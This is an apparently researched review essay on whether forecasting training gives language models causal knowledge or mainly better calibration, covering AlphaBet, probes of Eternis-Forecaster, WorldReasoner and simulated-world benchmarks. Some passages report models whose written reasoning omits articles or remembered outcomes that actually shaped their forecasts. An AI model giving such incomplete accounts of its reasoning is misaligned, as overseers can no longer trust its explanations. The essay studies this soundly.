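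The BLF scaffold makes an untrained model keep a written record of its beliefs and revise it after each search. Without changing the model's weights, it achieved more than half of AlphaBet's Brier improvement on Forecast-Dojo, but only about a quarter on FutureX. The scaffold also averages four attempts and keeps yes-or-no probabilities between 5% and 95%, which contributed to the improvement on Forecast-Dojo. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the paper on the original scaffold, notes that its model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on economic data series. Every Forecast-Dojo question comes from Polymarket, so there was probably a good deal of overconfidence to correct.

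Training on several dates per event also worked better than training on one, although both models used the outcomes of the same 1,028 events. The advantage was largest more than two weeks before an event closed, at 0.072, and smallest in the last three days, at 0.017.

The OpenForecaster recipe did worse. Ye and colleagues used it to train GLM-4.5-Air on about 52,000 new questions, each with a fixed set of passages. When the trained model could search for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo was worse, at 0.765 against 0.731. Ye and colleagues attribute the small gain in accuracy and the poor Brier score to training on fixed passages, which gave the model no practice at searching.

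The answer format may matter just as much. This model gives one outcome and a confidence, and Ye and colleagues divide the remaining probability equally among the other options. Suppose two candidates have chances of 50% and 40%, and six others share the remaining 10%. If the model gives the first candidate 50%, the second is assigned only about 7%, which worsens the model's expected score by about 0.13. On FutureX, which has its own answer format, the same model had a better Brier score than the untrained one.

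### Swapping articles and readers

To separate better searching from better probabilities, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained model and AlphaBet had each found for all 797 combinations of test event and date. They removed the models' search queries, reasoning and predictions. Four models without tools then made forecasts from the saved articles, and again with no articles.

| Model making the forecast | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
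|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Each row shows the effect of better searching. AlphaBet's articles improved every model's Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016. Because they also helped GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude, AlphaBet had found evidence that was more useful to other models, not just to itself.

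Comparing the last two rows shows the value of reporting better probabilities. Given the same articles, AlphaBet beat the untrained model by between 0.058 and 0.060. The total improvement was 0.074, from 0.702 to 0.628, so about four-fifths of it came from better probabilities and one-fifth from better searching.

That total is smaller than the headline improvement of 0.105, partly because the scoring differs. In the main results, a forecast that the scoring program can't use gets the worst possible score of 2, while in the swap experiment it is scored as if it gave every outcome the same probability. Some of the headline improvement may come from AlphaBet giving fewer unusable answers.

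Better searching added only a small gain because the untrained model already found most of the useful articles that AlphaBet did. Evidence still mattered, since having any articles at all improved the untrained model's score by about 0.10. In the Forecast-Dojo study, Ye and colleagues also found that search tools improved all 12 models they tested, and that forecasts improved most between dates when a lot of new evidence appeared.

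### Worse than knowing nothing

The last column of the table, which gives scores without articles, is the most informative for the two views. The untrained model scored 0.801 and AlphaBet scored 0.765, an improvement that Ye and colleagues report as 0.035. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771 on the same 230 events and 797 dates, so the three figures are comparable. Unusable answers can't explain why the untrained model did worse than this, because they are scored as equal probabilities too.

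Replacing all the untrained model's forecasts with equal probabilities would therefore have improved its score by 0.030, which is most of the improvement that training achieved. AlphaBet's remaining lead of 0.006 over equal probabilities is far too small to distinguish from chance with this many events.

Overconfidence can make a model score this badly even if it picks the right outcome more often than guessing would. In the Forecast-Dojo study, for example, gpt-oss-120b without tools was right 32% of the time, compared with the 23% expected from guessing, but its Brier score was 0.896.

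This part of AlphaBet's gain therefore comes mostly from reducing overconfidence. If training had also taught the model much about politics or economics, its score without articles should have fallen clearly below 0.771. Knowledge helps on these questions, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.650 on them without tools. AlphaBet had also read seven months of recent news during training, and that made little difference. This weakens the reply, which defenders of the learning view can also make about Mantic's experiment, that causal knowledge is of little use without current facts.

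### How standardised rewards cause overconfidence

One detail of AlphaBet's training algorithm shows how much a Brier score can change without any change in the model's knowledge. AlphaBet's training, like OpenForecaster's, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. Standard group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but AlphaBet's training omits this step.

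Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half of the model's attempts forecast 80% while the other half forecast 90%. Under the one-sided Brier score, the 90% forecasts do better by 0.03 if the event happens and worse by 0.17 if it doesn't. The 80% forecasts do better on average, because 0.8 × 0.03 is less than 0.2 × 0.17. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes the two differences equally large. The 90% forecasts then do better on average, because the event happens four times out of five, so training rewards overconfidence. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training in this example pushes the model's forecast towards about 96% instead of 80%.

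The outcome with the highest probability stays the same, so accuracy doesn't fall. Ye and colleagues trained two versions of the model with a logarithmic reward, one with the division and one without. The division worsened the Brier score from 0.687 to 0.779, a difference nearly as large as the whole gain from AlphaBet's training, but had no significant effect on accuracy. Most of the increase in the Brier score came from worse calibration rather than worse resolution.

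The distortion can produce overconfidence, but with several options, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another, depending on how much the rewards vary under each outcome.

### What "reporting" can hide

AlphaBet's advantage in reporting was about 0.06 with articles and 0.035 without them. Ye and colleagues suggest that AlphaBet also extracts more information from what it reads. The learning view could be right about this part, because the reporting gap covers everything between reading the articles and stating a probability.

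In the dock strike, suppose the model finds an article about a government threat to send in the army to run the port. A model that understands how unions respond to such threats will make a better forecast from that article than one that doesn't. The difference counts as reporting, just as exaggeration does. Causal knowledge could also affect the search, since a model that knows strikes usually end with a members' vote will look for news of the vote.

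A model can also get more out of an article by adjusting its estimates by the right amount. Igoe and colleagues measured this in their biology experiment by revealing the evidence one result at a time. When the untrained model answered without reasoning first, its estimates shifted about eight times more than the outcomes justified, although random variation between its answers exaggerates that figure. After reinforcement learning, the shifts were close to the right size. But the version that was best at telling true hypotheses from false ones still overreacted by a factor of more than two. Adjusting by the right amount and knowing which hypotheses tend to be true are therefore partly separate skills.

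### Recalibrating both models first

Researchers could separate calibration from inference by adjusting both models' forecasts with a curve fitted to earlier events, then repeating the swap. For questions with several options, they could raise every probability to the same power and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Any advantage AlphaBet kept with the same articles would come from better inference or steadier judgement. The 80 events that Ye and colleagues set aside for choosing their settings would be enough to fit a curve with one adjustable number.

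Igoe and colleagues made a similar comparison using yes-or-no questions about biology. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) did the same for OpenForecaster and the model from *Future-as-Label*, using 1,614 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Both groups rescaled the probabilities with a curve with two adjustable numbers. The table shows how much training improved the Brier score before and after they rescaled both models.

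| Comparison | Gain from training | Gain after rescaling both models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, answering immediately | 0.140 | 0.040 |
| Biology, reasoning first | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| OpenForecaster against Qwen3-8B | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| *Future-as-Label* model against Qwen3-32B | 0.021 | 0.004 |

Calibration accounts for about two-thirds to nine-tenths of the gain in every case. If AlphaBet is similar, most of its reporting gain would disappear too.

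The rest of the improvement is better ranking of events. OpenForecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't 66.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for Qwen3-8B. Rescaling can't produce that gain, but averaging can. When Dai and colleagues averaged ten forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-8B, the figure rose to 66.1%. The average of ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B reached 70.0%, higher than the 67.7% for a single forecast from the trained model. The trained models would probably benefit from averaging as well, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it does show that the untrained models could achieve much of the better ranking without the training.

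Rescaling did not improve Qwen3-8B's Brier score when Dai and colleagues applied their curves to 3,208 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi. OpenForecaster stayed ahead by 0.014, which suggests that training can improve forecasts where a simple correction fails. But on the same questions, the *Future-as-Label* model scored 0.020 worse than its untrained base.

Rescaling all the probabilities together can't explain AlphaBet's rise in accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%, because it never changes which outcome is ranked most likely. The BLF scaffold achieved nearly half of that rise without training, and better articles and fewer unusable answers could explain some of the rest. Ye and colleagues report only Brier scores for the swap experiment. Comparing the accuracy of the untrained model and AlphaBet on the same articles would show how much of the rise comes from better inference.

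## Whether correct forecasts rest on causal reasoning

Forecasters usually mention causes when they explain their forecasts. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to look for sixty patterns of reasoning in 55,463 written explanations from the Good Judgment Project. They found causal reasoning in 77% of the explanations and statistical reasoning, such as starting from a base rate, in 19%. Since most explanations mention causes, finding causes in the explanation of a correct forecast doesn't show that the forecast depended on them.

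The patterns predicted accuracy to some extent. A score combining them correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season, where luck matters less. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than at picking out the best ones. People who rated the explanations strongly favoured long ones, although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy.

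Language models also write out their reasoning, and researchers can test it in ways that are impossible with people. They can hide one article and ask the same question again, or make the model answer without reasoning first.

### Removing and planting articles

Eternis-Forecaster is a Qwen3 model that Eternis trained to forecast. In July 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reported testing it on questions from OpenForesight, the dataset behind OpenForecaster. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments, and the researchers reviewed them. The 8-billion-parameter version was right about 37% of the time, while its stated confidence averaged about 50%.

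Researchers removed one news article at a time from the model's input and measured how much its stated confidence and the wording of its reasoning changed. Wording also varies between attempts at an identical prompt, so they subtracted that variation. Suppose a model gives a minister a 70% chance of resigning, but only 55% when an article about the minister losing an ally is removed. If its reasoning discusses the same opinion polls both times and never mentions the ally, it leaves out something that affected the forecast.

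Removing an article moved the confidence by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

That figure may be too high. Each confidence was an average of only three attempts. If single attempts had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, chance alone would push about 35% of the comparisons past the five-point threshold, the same share that actually passed it. Some of the 107 articles may therefore have had no influence that the reasoning could have mentioned. The measure of wording also compares words and characters rather than meaning, so it could miss a small edit that reverses an argument.

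The model disclosed its use of planted evidence much more often. The researchers added one misleading article, written by Claude, to each of 489 questions. The model followed the article and cited it on 81% of the questions, and mentioned it without following it on another 15%. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions.

The researchers conclude that the model treats any plausible article as strong evidence. That is a weakness in a forecaster, but it is little evidence about the model's causal knowledge, because a reader who can't check a report has good reason to take it seriously. A more revealing test would compare how the model responds to false articles that make causal sense and to false articles that don't, such as one in which a party leaves a coalition and the government's majority grows.

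Models can also leave what they remember from training out of their stated reasoning. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models forecast events whose outcomes they had probably read about better than events after their knowledge cutoffs, even when told to ignore those outcomes.

The models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning kept the larger advantage, although 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't mention anything they were meant to ignore. Differences in question difficulty don't seem to explain the advantage. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran past the outcomes, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data stopped earlier. The two scored about the same on questions whose outcomes neither could have known. So reasoning that looks like a careful forecast can accompany an answer that comes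 partly from memory.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Goodfire's researchers also tested the 32-billion-parameter version of Eternis-Forecaster with forced answering, in which they insert an empty reasoning section so that the model has to answer immediately. They compared these forced answers with the answer the model gave most often after reasoning.

| Questions | Forced answer matches the usual answer | Correlation between forced and usual confidence |
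|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test set | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 56% | 0.78 |

A match of 67% is relatively high, because the model can give different answers to the same question. For the smaller version, between 30% and 66% of reasoned attempts gave its most common answer, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed.

Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the test set, and by less on the Al Jazeera questions. On two-thirds of the questions, it mainly increased confidence in the answer the model already favoured. When that answer was wrong, the model still gave it after reasoning 72% of the time, and switched to the right answer 4% of the time.

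If the model predicted events by simulating them step by step, removing the written steps should have hurt its forecasts more, as it does with answers to hard science questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b at different points in their reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the models' early answers were little better than guesses and improved as the reasoning went on. On MMLU, where most questions ask for facts, the final answer was usually available almost from the start.

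Forecasting looks more like recalling facts in this respect. But both of those models are general reasoning models, so early commitment isn't specific to forecasting training. Missing information could also explain the small gain. A science question contains everything needed to work out the answer, whereas a forecasting question may depend on facts that nobody has supplied. Even a forecaster with an excellent causal model would gain little by thinking longer about a vote if it can't identify the deciding members.

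The supplied articles clearly affected accuracy. The smaller version of Eternis-Forecaster was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles contained the correct answer, and 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't. Reading the answer probably explains only part of this gap, because journalists tend to name the likely winner, so questions whose answers appear in the news are also easier.

Most correct answers were to questions whose input articles didn't contain the answer. The answer appeared in the input for 16% of the questions on which the forced answers were most concentrated, and for 5% of those on which they were most spread out. If the overall share was about 10%, roughly three-quarters of the correct answers were given without the answer in the input.

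But background knowledge needn't be causal. One test question was where a rapper charged with a terrorism offence would first appear in court, and the retrieval program found no relevant articles. A model can still give the correct answer, Westminster Magistrates' Court, if it has learned that terrorism cases in England normally start there.

### What the model registers but doesn't report

Forced answering shows that much of a forecast exists before any reasoning appears. Goodfire's researchers trained probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. The smaller Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the best probe. Both rated a right answer above a wrong one about 76% of the time. Probes ranked answers almost as well at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

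They repeated the test on GLM-4.5-Air, the model from which Ye and colleagues made AlphaBet, without giving it any forecasting training.

| Model | Ranking by stated confidence | Ranking by probe | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, no forecasting training | 69% | 78% | 0.255 | 0.102 |
| Eternis-Forecaster, 8 billion parameters | 76% | 76% | 0.093 | 0.044 |

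A probe of GLM-4.5-Air's internal activity already separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence did. In Eternis-Forecaster, stated confidence did this as well as the probe. This is consistent with the elicitation view, which proposes that forecasting training teaches a model to report information about its own reliability that it already has.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in size and origin and received different articles. The probes were also trained on question outcomes (3,945 questions for GLM-4.5-Air), so some of the skill comes from the probes themselves.

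Comparing Eternis-Forecaster with the untrained Qwen3 would be better, but the researchers tested untrained Qwen3-8B only on mathematics. A probe ranked its mathematics answers correctly 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the best other measure of confidence. After different training designed to improve calibration, the figures were 93% and 87%, so the gap narrowed by more than half, again without any forecasting.

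These probes detect whether an answer is likely to be right, not why an event will happen. A model could still reason causally without reporting it. Othello-GPT, for example, computes the state of the board without writing out any reasoning.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave eight language models 80 causal questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time. The models often erred by following common sense instead of the premises. A probe trained only on ordinary questions recovered the right answer from the models' internal activity at least 96.9% of the time.

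The models seemed to use this information. In one of them, removing the direction that carried it erased 96% of the difference between the model's responses to a question and to the same question with cause and effect swapped. But pushing the activity along that direction didn't change the answers, while copying in the whole internal state from a matching ordinary question corrected 57% of the wrong ones.

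The result shows that a model can represent a causal relation without expressing it. It is weaker evidence that models can infer causes the text leaves out, as a forecaster working from articles has to do. The smoking question states the relation outright, and the probe was already 97% accurate on a model with only half a billion parameters, so the probe may be detecting what the text says about cause and effect.

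### Grading causal accounts in hindsight

Even if a model's written reasoning is only part of its computation, models that describe the right causes might still make better forecasts. WorldReasoner, a benchmark from June 2026, tests this with 345 questions about past events. Nearly three-quarters come from news articles and the rest from Polymarket. Half of the questions opened at least 86 days before they resolved.

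For each question, AI agents read articles published after the outcome and draw a graph of how it came about. Its nodes are dated events, and its arrows mark links such as "causes", "prevents" or "triggers". The agents also estimate how strongly each event pushed towards or away from the outcome, and their confidence in that estimate. The five events with the highest product of strength and confidence become the key events.

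A model then forecasts as of an earlier date. In some settings it can search for articles published by that date, and in some it has to draw its own causal graph before forecasting. Key-event recall is the share of the five key events that appear in the model's graph with a similar description and a date within a week of the correct one.

The developers tested six models from Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI on up to 120 questions each. They left out questions that opened before a model's knowledge cutoff, which lowered GPT-5.4's unaided accuracy from 69% to 53%. The figures below pool the remaining 525 forecasts per setting.

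| What the model could do | Accuracy | Key-event recall | Recall in correct forecasts | Recall in incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 58.7% | – | – | – |
| Draw a graph from memory | 56.6% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search | 68.8% | – | – | – |
| Search and draw a graph | 64.4% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Search and draw a graph, close to the outcome | 74.7% | 14.4% | 15.0% | 12.9% |

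In a sixth setting, models could use current sources with no date limit. They were right 89% of the time, but they may have found the outcomes in those sources rather than predicted them.

Search raised accuracy by 10 points. Asking for causal reasoning without search made almost no difference, with 11 fewer correct forecasts out of 525. Having the models draw a graph as well as search lowered accuracy by more than 4 points compared with search alone. Both accuracy and the quality of the probabilities fell for all six models. The six results are not independent, because the models answered many of the same questions, but they give no sign that drawing the graph helped.

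When models could search, correct forecasts recovered slightly more of the key events than incorrect ones. Correct forecasts had a recall of 10.8%, or an average of 0.54 of the five key events, compared with 0.40 for incorrect forecasts, a difference of about one event for every seven questions. Easier questions alone could produce this difference, because a well-reported story makes both the outcome and the events leading up to it easier to find.

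Correct and incorrect forecasts differed more clearly in the quality of their sources. When models searched and drew a graph, 63% of the sources behind correct forecasts also appeared in the hindsight evidence, compared with 48% for incorrect ones. When models searched without drawing a graph, the figures were 64% and 62%.

### What the graphs can measure

Recall was low partly because the task is hard. A graph that traces the path to an outcome will probably include events from after the forecast date, and a model can't be expected to predict a particular resignation or court filing to within a week. Recall was highest close to the outcome, when more of the key events had already happened. The matching was also strict about wording, and a more flexible method raised recall from 9.8% to 14.2% for models with search and a graph.

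The hindsight graphs are approximate. Human reviewers checked 492 of their 8,087 events and accepted 68%. They rejected 23% for factual errors, most often because the cited article didn't support the event, and left the rest undecided. Nobody checked every causal link. Causal links are harder to verify than dates, and historians still argue about what caused wars that ended a century ago.

The method also assumes that every outcome has a long causal history. A graph must have a chain of at least three steps, more than ten events and at least twenty sources. If it fails any of these requirements, the program adds intermediate causes and tries again. An event like the 2011 stabbing of the South Korean coast guard officer would therefore either be given a chain of causes or drop out of the benchmark, even if nothing in the earlier news made the stabbing likely.

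The developers checked the graphs against Polymarket prices. The overall direction of the events in a graph matched the overall price movement for 75% of 81 questions. But the agents that built the graphs had access to the outcome, and prices normally end up close to it, so the two would often agree anyway. The direction of a single event matched the price movement around its date only 60% of the time.

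Drawing a causal graph on request, even a perfect one, is not the same as having a causal model. A language model can list plausible links because articles describe them, then choose its probability in some other way. With search and a graph, GPT-4o was the least accurate model, at 55%, yet close to the outcome it recovered 12.6% of the key events, about as many as Gemini 3 Pro. A model that draws no graph may also rely on causal knowledge without stating it, just as an experienced diplomat may judge a negotiation well but struggle to explain why.

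Researchers could test whether a model's forecast depends on its graph by editing the graph. If the graph includes a link from a strike to the government being forced to negotiate, they could delete that link, keep the articles the same and ask the model for the probability again. If the forecast never changes after such edits, it doesn't depend on the graph.

### The missing comparison

Neither study shows whether forecasting training changes how a model represents causes. Goodfire's researchers looked inside a trained forecaster but not the same model before that training. WorldReasoner's developers tested general models and looked only at the models' written output.

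Work on mathematics shows how researchers could make the comparison. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to track changes in a small Qwen model during training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Features from separately trained autoencoders are hard to match, so they trained a single autoencoder on activity from before, during and after the model's training.

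Only about ten features changed much. Those that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps, while some that responded to the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. When Du and colleagues artificially strengthened the first group in the untrained model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after training. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less in both cases, so the model had mainly learned how to present its answers.

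That supports the elicitation view for short training runs. But another 2,000 steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30% to 41%, so longer training may do more than elicit existing abilities. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used a related method that learns shared features for two models at once, and found that a trained model and its base model have most features in common.

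For forecasting, researchers could apply the same method to Qwen3-8B and OpenForecaster, using the same articles for both. They would need to look for checkable facts that affect an outcome, such as whether a government still has a majority or a union has accepted an offer. Pairs of articles that differ only in such a fact would help separate the fact from the wording around it.

If the learning view is right, OpenForecaster should represent these facts more accurately than Qwen3-8B does. If the elicitation view is right, only the facts' influence on the forecasts should grow. To test this, researchers would have to edit the facts inside each network and measure how much its forecasts change. They would also need to set aside changes in answer format and general confidence, which may well be the largest changes in a forecaster trained on Brier scores.

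## Simulated worlds: forecasts about conditions and interventions

Real history happens only once, so nobody can check a forecast of what a different decision would have led to. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute therefore turned to simulated worlds, as IARPA had done with human forecasters. *ForecastBench-Sim* (November 2026) describes their test for language models.

### Replaying a saved world

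The researchers run a simulated world up to a chosen moment and save it. They give a language model a written report on the world's state and history, and ask it questions about the world's future. They replay the saved world 1,000 times, changing only the seed that determines the simulator's random events. If an earthquake strikes a city within five years in 300 of the 1,000 replays, they take the earthquake's true probability to be 30%.

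Yes-or-no forecasts are scored by the excess Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, called regret earlier. If the true probability of the earthquake is 30%, a model that forecasts 50% has an excess score of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

Replays make scoring far more precise. In the earlier example, detecting a difference of 0.04 between two forecasts took about 84 questions with real outcomes. One question is enough with replays, because 1,000 replays give its true probability to within a few percentage points.

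Replays also provide answers for conditional and interventional forecasts that real history can't. For a conditional forecast, the researchers counted how often Y happened in the replays where X happened. For an interventional forecast, they changed the saved world, for example by vaccinating part of its population, and replayed it from there. They tested 24 general models on three problems, each with its own simulator.

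### Rare events in a city without a mayor

Micropolis is the open-source version of SimCity, a game in which the player builds and runs a city. The researchers let 15 of its cities run without a player and asked about events such as train crashes and nuclear meltdowns. For 940 of the questions, the event happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of replays.

All 24 models overestimated the probability of these rare events. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true probabilities averaged 1.5%. Answering 5% every time would have beaten every model, though to choose that answer a forecaster would have to know in advance that all the questions were about rare events. Sixteen models beat a fairer baseline, the frequency of the same event in the other cities.

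Some of the overestimation comes from grouping the questions by their true probability. Suppose two cities look identical in the reports, but the true chance of a meltdown is 2% in one and 18% in the other. The best possible forecast is 10% for both. Only the 2% question counts as a rare event, and there the forecaster seems to overestimate the risk by eight percentage points.

The prompt also affects the forecasts. In a side test, eight models overestimated by 15 points on average when each prompt contained one question and by 7 points when it contained 50. On about a quarter of the single-question prompts, GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 65%, a number that appeared as an example in the instructions.

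The researchers also tested the models on 206 true-or-false statements about how Micropolis works. Models with higher scores on this test forecast better on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was still 0.59 after the researchers controlled for general capability. For rare events, the same control reduced the correlation from 0.58 to 0.12.

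The result for ordinary events supports one premise of the learning view, that knowing how a system works helps in forecasting it. It doesn't show where models get that knowledge. The test may favour some models, since Claude Fable drafted the statements and got the highest score.

### Learning a new fact in FreeCiv

FreeCiv is an open-source version of Civilization. The researchers saved eight games at turn 60, each with five civilisations controlled by the game's own AI. A model first forecast whether a later event would happen, such as a cease-fire between two civilisations by turn 120. The researchers then revealed one thing that happened between turns 61 and 90, for example that a third civilisation had gained at least four cities, and asked for the forecast again. They did this for 400 combinations of question and fact.

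In 185 of the combinations, the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points. The models moved their forecasts in the right direction in 86% to 94% of these cases. They were reacting to the facts and not just to being asked twice. Repeating 100 of the questions without revealing anything moved forecasts by 3 points on average, compared with 19 points when the fact was revealed.

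The size of the revisions was the problem. Forecasts moved by an average of 18 points, while the true probabilities moved by only 7. Individual revisions were often far too large, too small or unnecessary, but the models didn't simply exaggerate every change. For each combination, the average of all the models' revisions followed the true change almost one for one, though with a lot of scatter. Revising left the models' average excess score almost unchanged, at 0.119.

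Revising did the most harm when the fact was about the quantity being forecast, for example when the fact was that a civilisation had lost three cities and the question was how many it would have later. On these questions, 23 of the 24 models would have done better to keep their first forecasts.

Poor starting forecasts may explain part of this. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and a revealed setback lowers it to 50%. A model that starts at 35% and correctly subtracts ten points ends at 25%. Its excess score is then 0.0625, compared with 0.0225 if it had stayed at 35%. The models did tend to start too low in FreeCiv, where their forecasts averaged 31% on 750 questions whose true probabilities averaged 50%.

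No model beat a baseline that ignored the revealed fact. The baseline scored 0.064, compared with 0.089 for the best model, OpenAI's o3. But the comparison favored the baseline, because it used the frequency of similar events in replays of the other seven games, which the models never saw.

A forecaster who knew the event's true probability beforehand but ignored the fact would have scored 0.015. So most of the models' error came from lacking base rates for how these games usually develop. They were fairly good at predicting whether a fact should raise or lower a forecast.

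### Vaccinating a simulated population

Starsim simulates the spread of a disease from person to person. The researchers created four epidemics, each in a population of 5,000, and saved them on day 20. They asked how many people would be newly infected by day 40 and by day 60. In some prompts, they added that on day 21 a quarter, half or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine that cuts the risk of infection at each exposure by 95%.

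The table gives the median number of new infections for the epidemic that spread most slowly.

| Share vaccinated on day 21 | New infections by day 40 | New infections by day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,669 | 2,824 |
| 25% | 863 | 1,383 |
| 50% | 388 | 494 |
| 90% | 55 | 55 |

Here the models gave five percentiles instead of a single probability. The score measures how much worse these percentiles fit the replays than the replays' own percentiles do, so 0 is perfect.

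All 23 models that answered every vaccination question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, scoring between 0.18 and 1.82 compared with the baseline's 2.86 (lower is better). That baseline is easy to beat, since a forecaster who ignores a 90% vaccination campaign may predict thousands of infections when there are only 55. In the vaccinated worlds, 22 of the 23 models also scored better with their vaccine forecasts than with their own no-vaccine forecasts, which is stronger evidence that they used the intervention sensibly.

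But these questions don't test whether a model can distinguish an intervention from a correlation. The prompt describes exactly what the vaccine does, and the simulator chooses who gets it at random, so vaccination and infection have no common cause. A harder test would use records from regions that vaccinate only when an outbreak is bad, so that vaccination correlates with more infections. A model would then have to recognise that the vaccine still reduces infections.

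The forecasts without vaccination were less impressive, with only 7 of the 24 models beating a standard epidemic equation called SIR, which divides the population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. A forecaster calculates each day's new infections by multiplying the number of infectious people by the number of daily contacts each has, the chance of infection per contact, and the share of people still susceptible. For the slowest epidemic on day 20, this gives 327 × 6 × 0.03 × 0.914, or about 54 new infections. About a tenth of the infectious people, or 33, recover that day. Repeating the calculation for each day up to day 40 gives the forecast.

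The prompt named the SIR model and supplied all these numbers. The equation is also standard textbook material, so it was almost certainly in the models' pretraining data. Most of the models failed to fully use what they had already learned, which is the kind of failure central to the elicitation view.

The amount of reasoning seems to have mattered, though reasoning wasn't sufficient to beat the equation. The researchers set reasoning to the lowest level each model allowed. Eight models did no hidden reasoning before answering, and none of them beat the equation. Among the models that did reason, seven beat it and nine lost to it. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model that used about 1,700 tokens of reasoning per answer, had the best (lowest) score, 0.23. GPT-5 is more capable overall but used no reasoning, and scored 0.81.

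### How much of this is general capability

The researchers combined the results from all three simulators into one score per model and compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises performance on many public benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.86 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.93). It was 0.67 (0.34 to 0.85) for the vaccination questions alone and 0.38 (0.01 to 0.65) for the FreeCiv questions with a revealed fact.

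They then checked whether the simulations also measure a forecasting skill separate from general capability. If the simulations do, a model that forecasts simulated worlds better than its general capability suggests should do the same for real events. The table compares the combined score with three benchmarks of real-world forecasting.

| Benchmark of real events | Models in common | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for capability | 95% interval after controlling |
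|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus FutureEval | 18 | 0.90 | 0.59 | −0.04 to 0.88 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.86 | 0.67 | −0.47 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 | −0.25 | −0.70 to 0.49 |

All three intervals in the last column include zero. The first two rows weakly suggest a separate forecasting skill, but there are too few models in common to establish one.

This evidence favours the elicitation view. General models became better at forecasting under an intervention as they became more capable overall, without needing training on forecasting questions. But the experiment didn't compare a forecasting-trained model with its base model, so it can't show what forecasting training would have added. OpenForecaster and its base model, Qwen3-8B, would be an obvious pair to test.

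The conclusion is also limited because more reasoning might have changed the results, though probably not enough to make the FreeCiv forecasts useful. When allowed somewhat more reasoning on 200 FreeCiv questions, five of seven models improved, but all seven still did worse than answering 50% every time.

The written reports were also incomplete. For example, the FreeCiv report contains no map, while the replays start from the full saved game. So even the best possible reader would have some excess error. But the missing information can't explain the poor results against the SIR equation, because that equation used only what was in the report.

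Finally, the models' training data probably includes text about these simulators. SimCity and Civilization have been popular for decades, and both have open-source versions. A more capable model may simply have memorized more about them. The researchers suggest withholding or changing some of the rules, which would test whether a model can infer how an unfamiliar world behaves.

### Building causal forecasts from conditional ones

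According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year before the new benchmark and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions.

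They also proposed, as described earlier, that AI could build a causal forecast from conditional forecasts for many combinations of variables. At least one company is already trying something similar, but Alexander found no studies of how well it works.

The method works only if the variables include all the common causes of the action and the outcome, and these are measured well. Suppose the forecaster in the economy-driven world can't observe directly whether the economy is good or bad, but has a survey that is right 80% of the time. Conditioning on the survey only reduces the false effect of an opposition victory from 20 points to 14. Forecasting more combinations won't remove the remaining 14 points if they all rely on the same survey.

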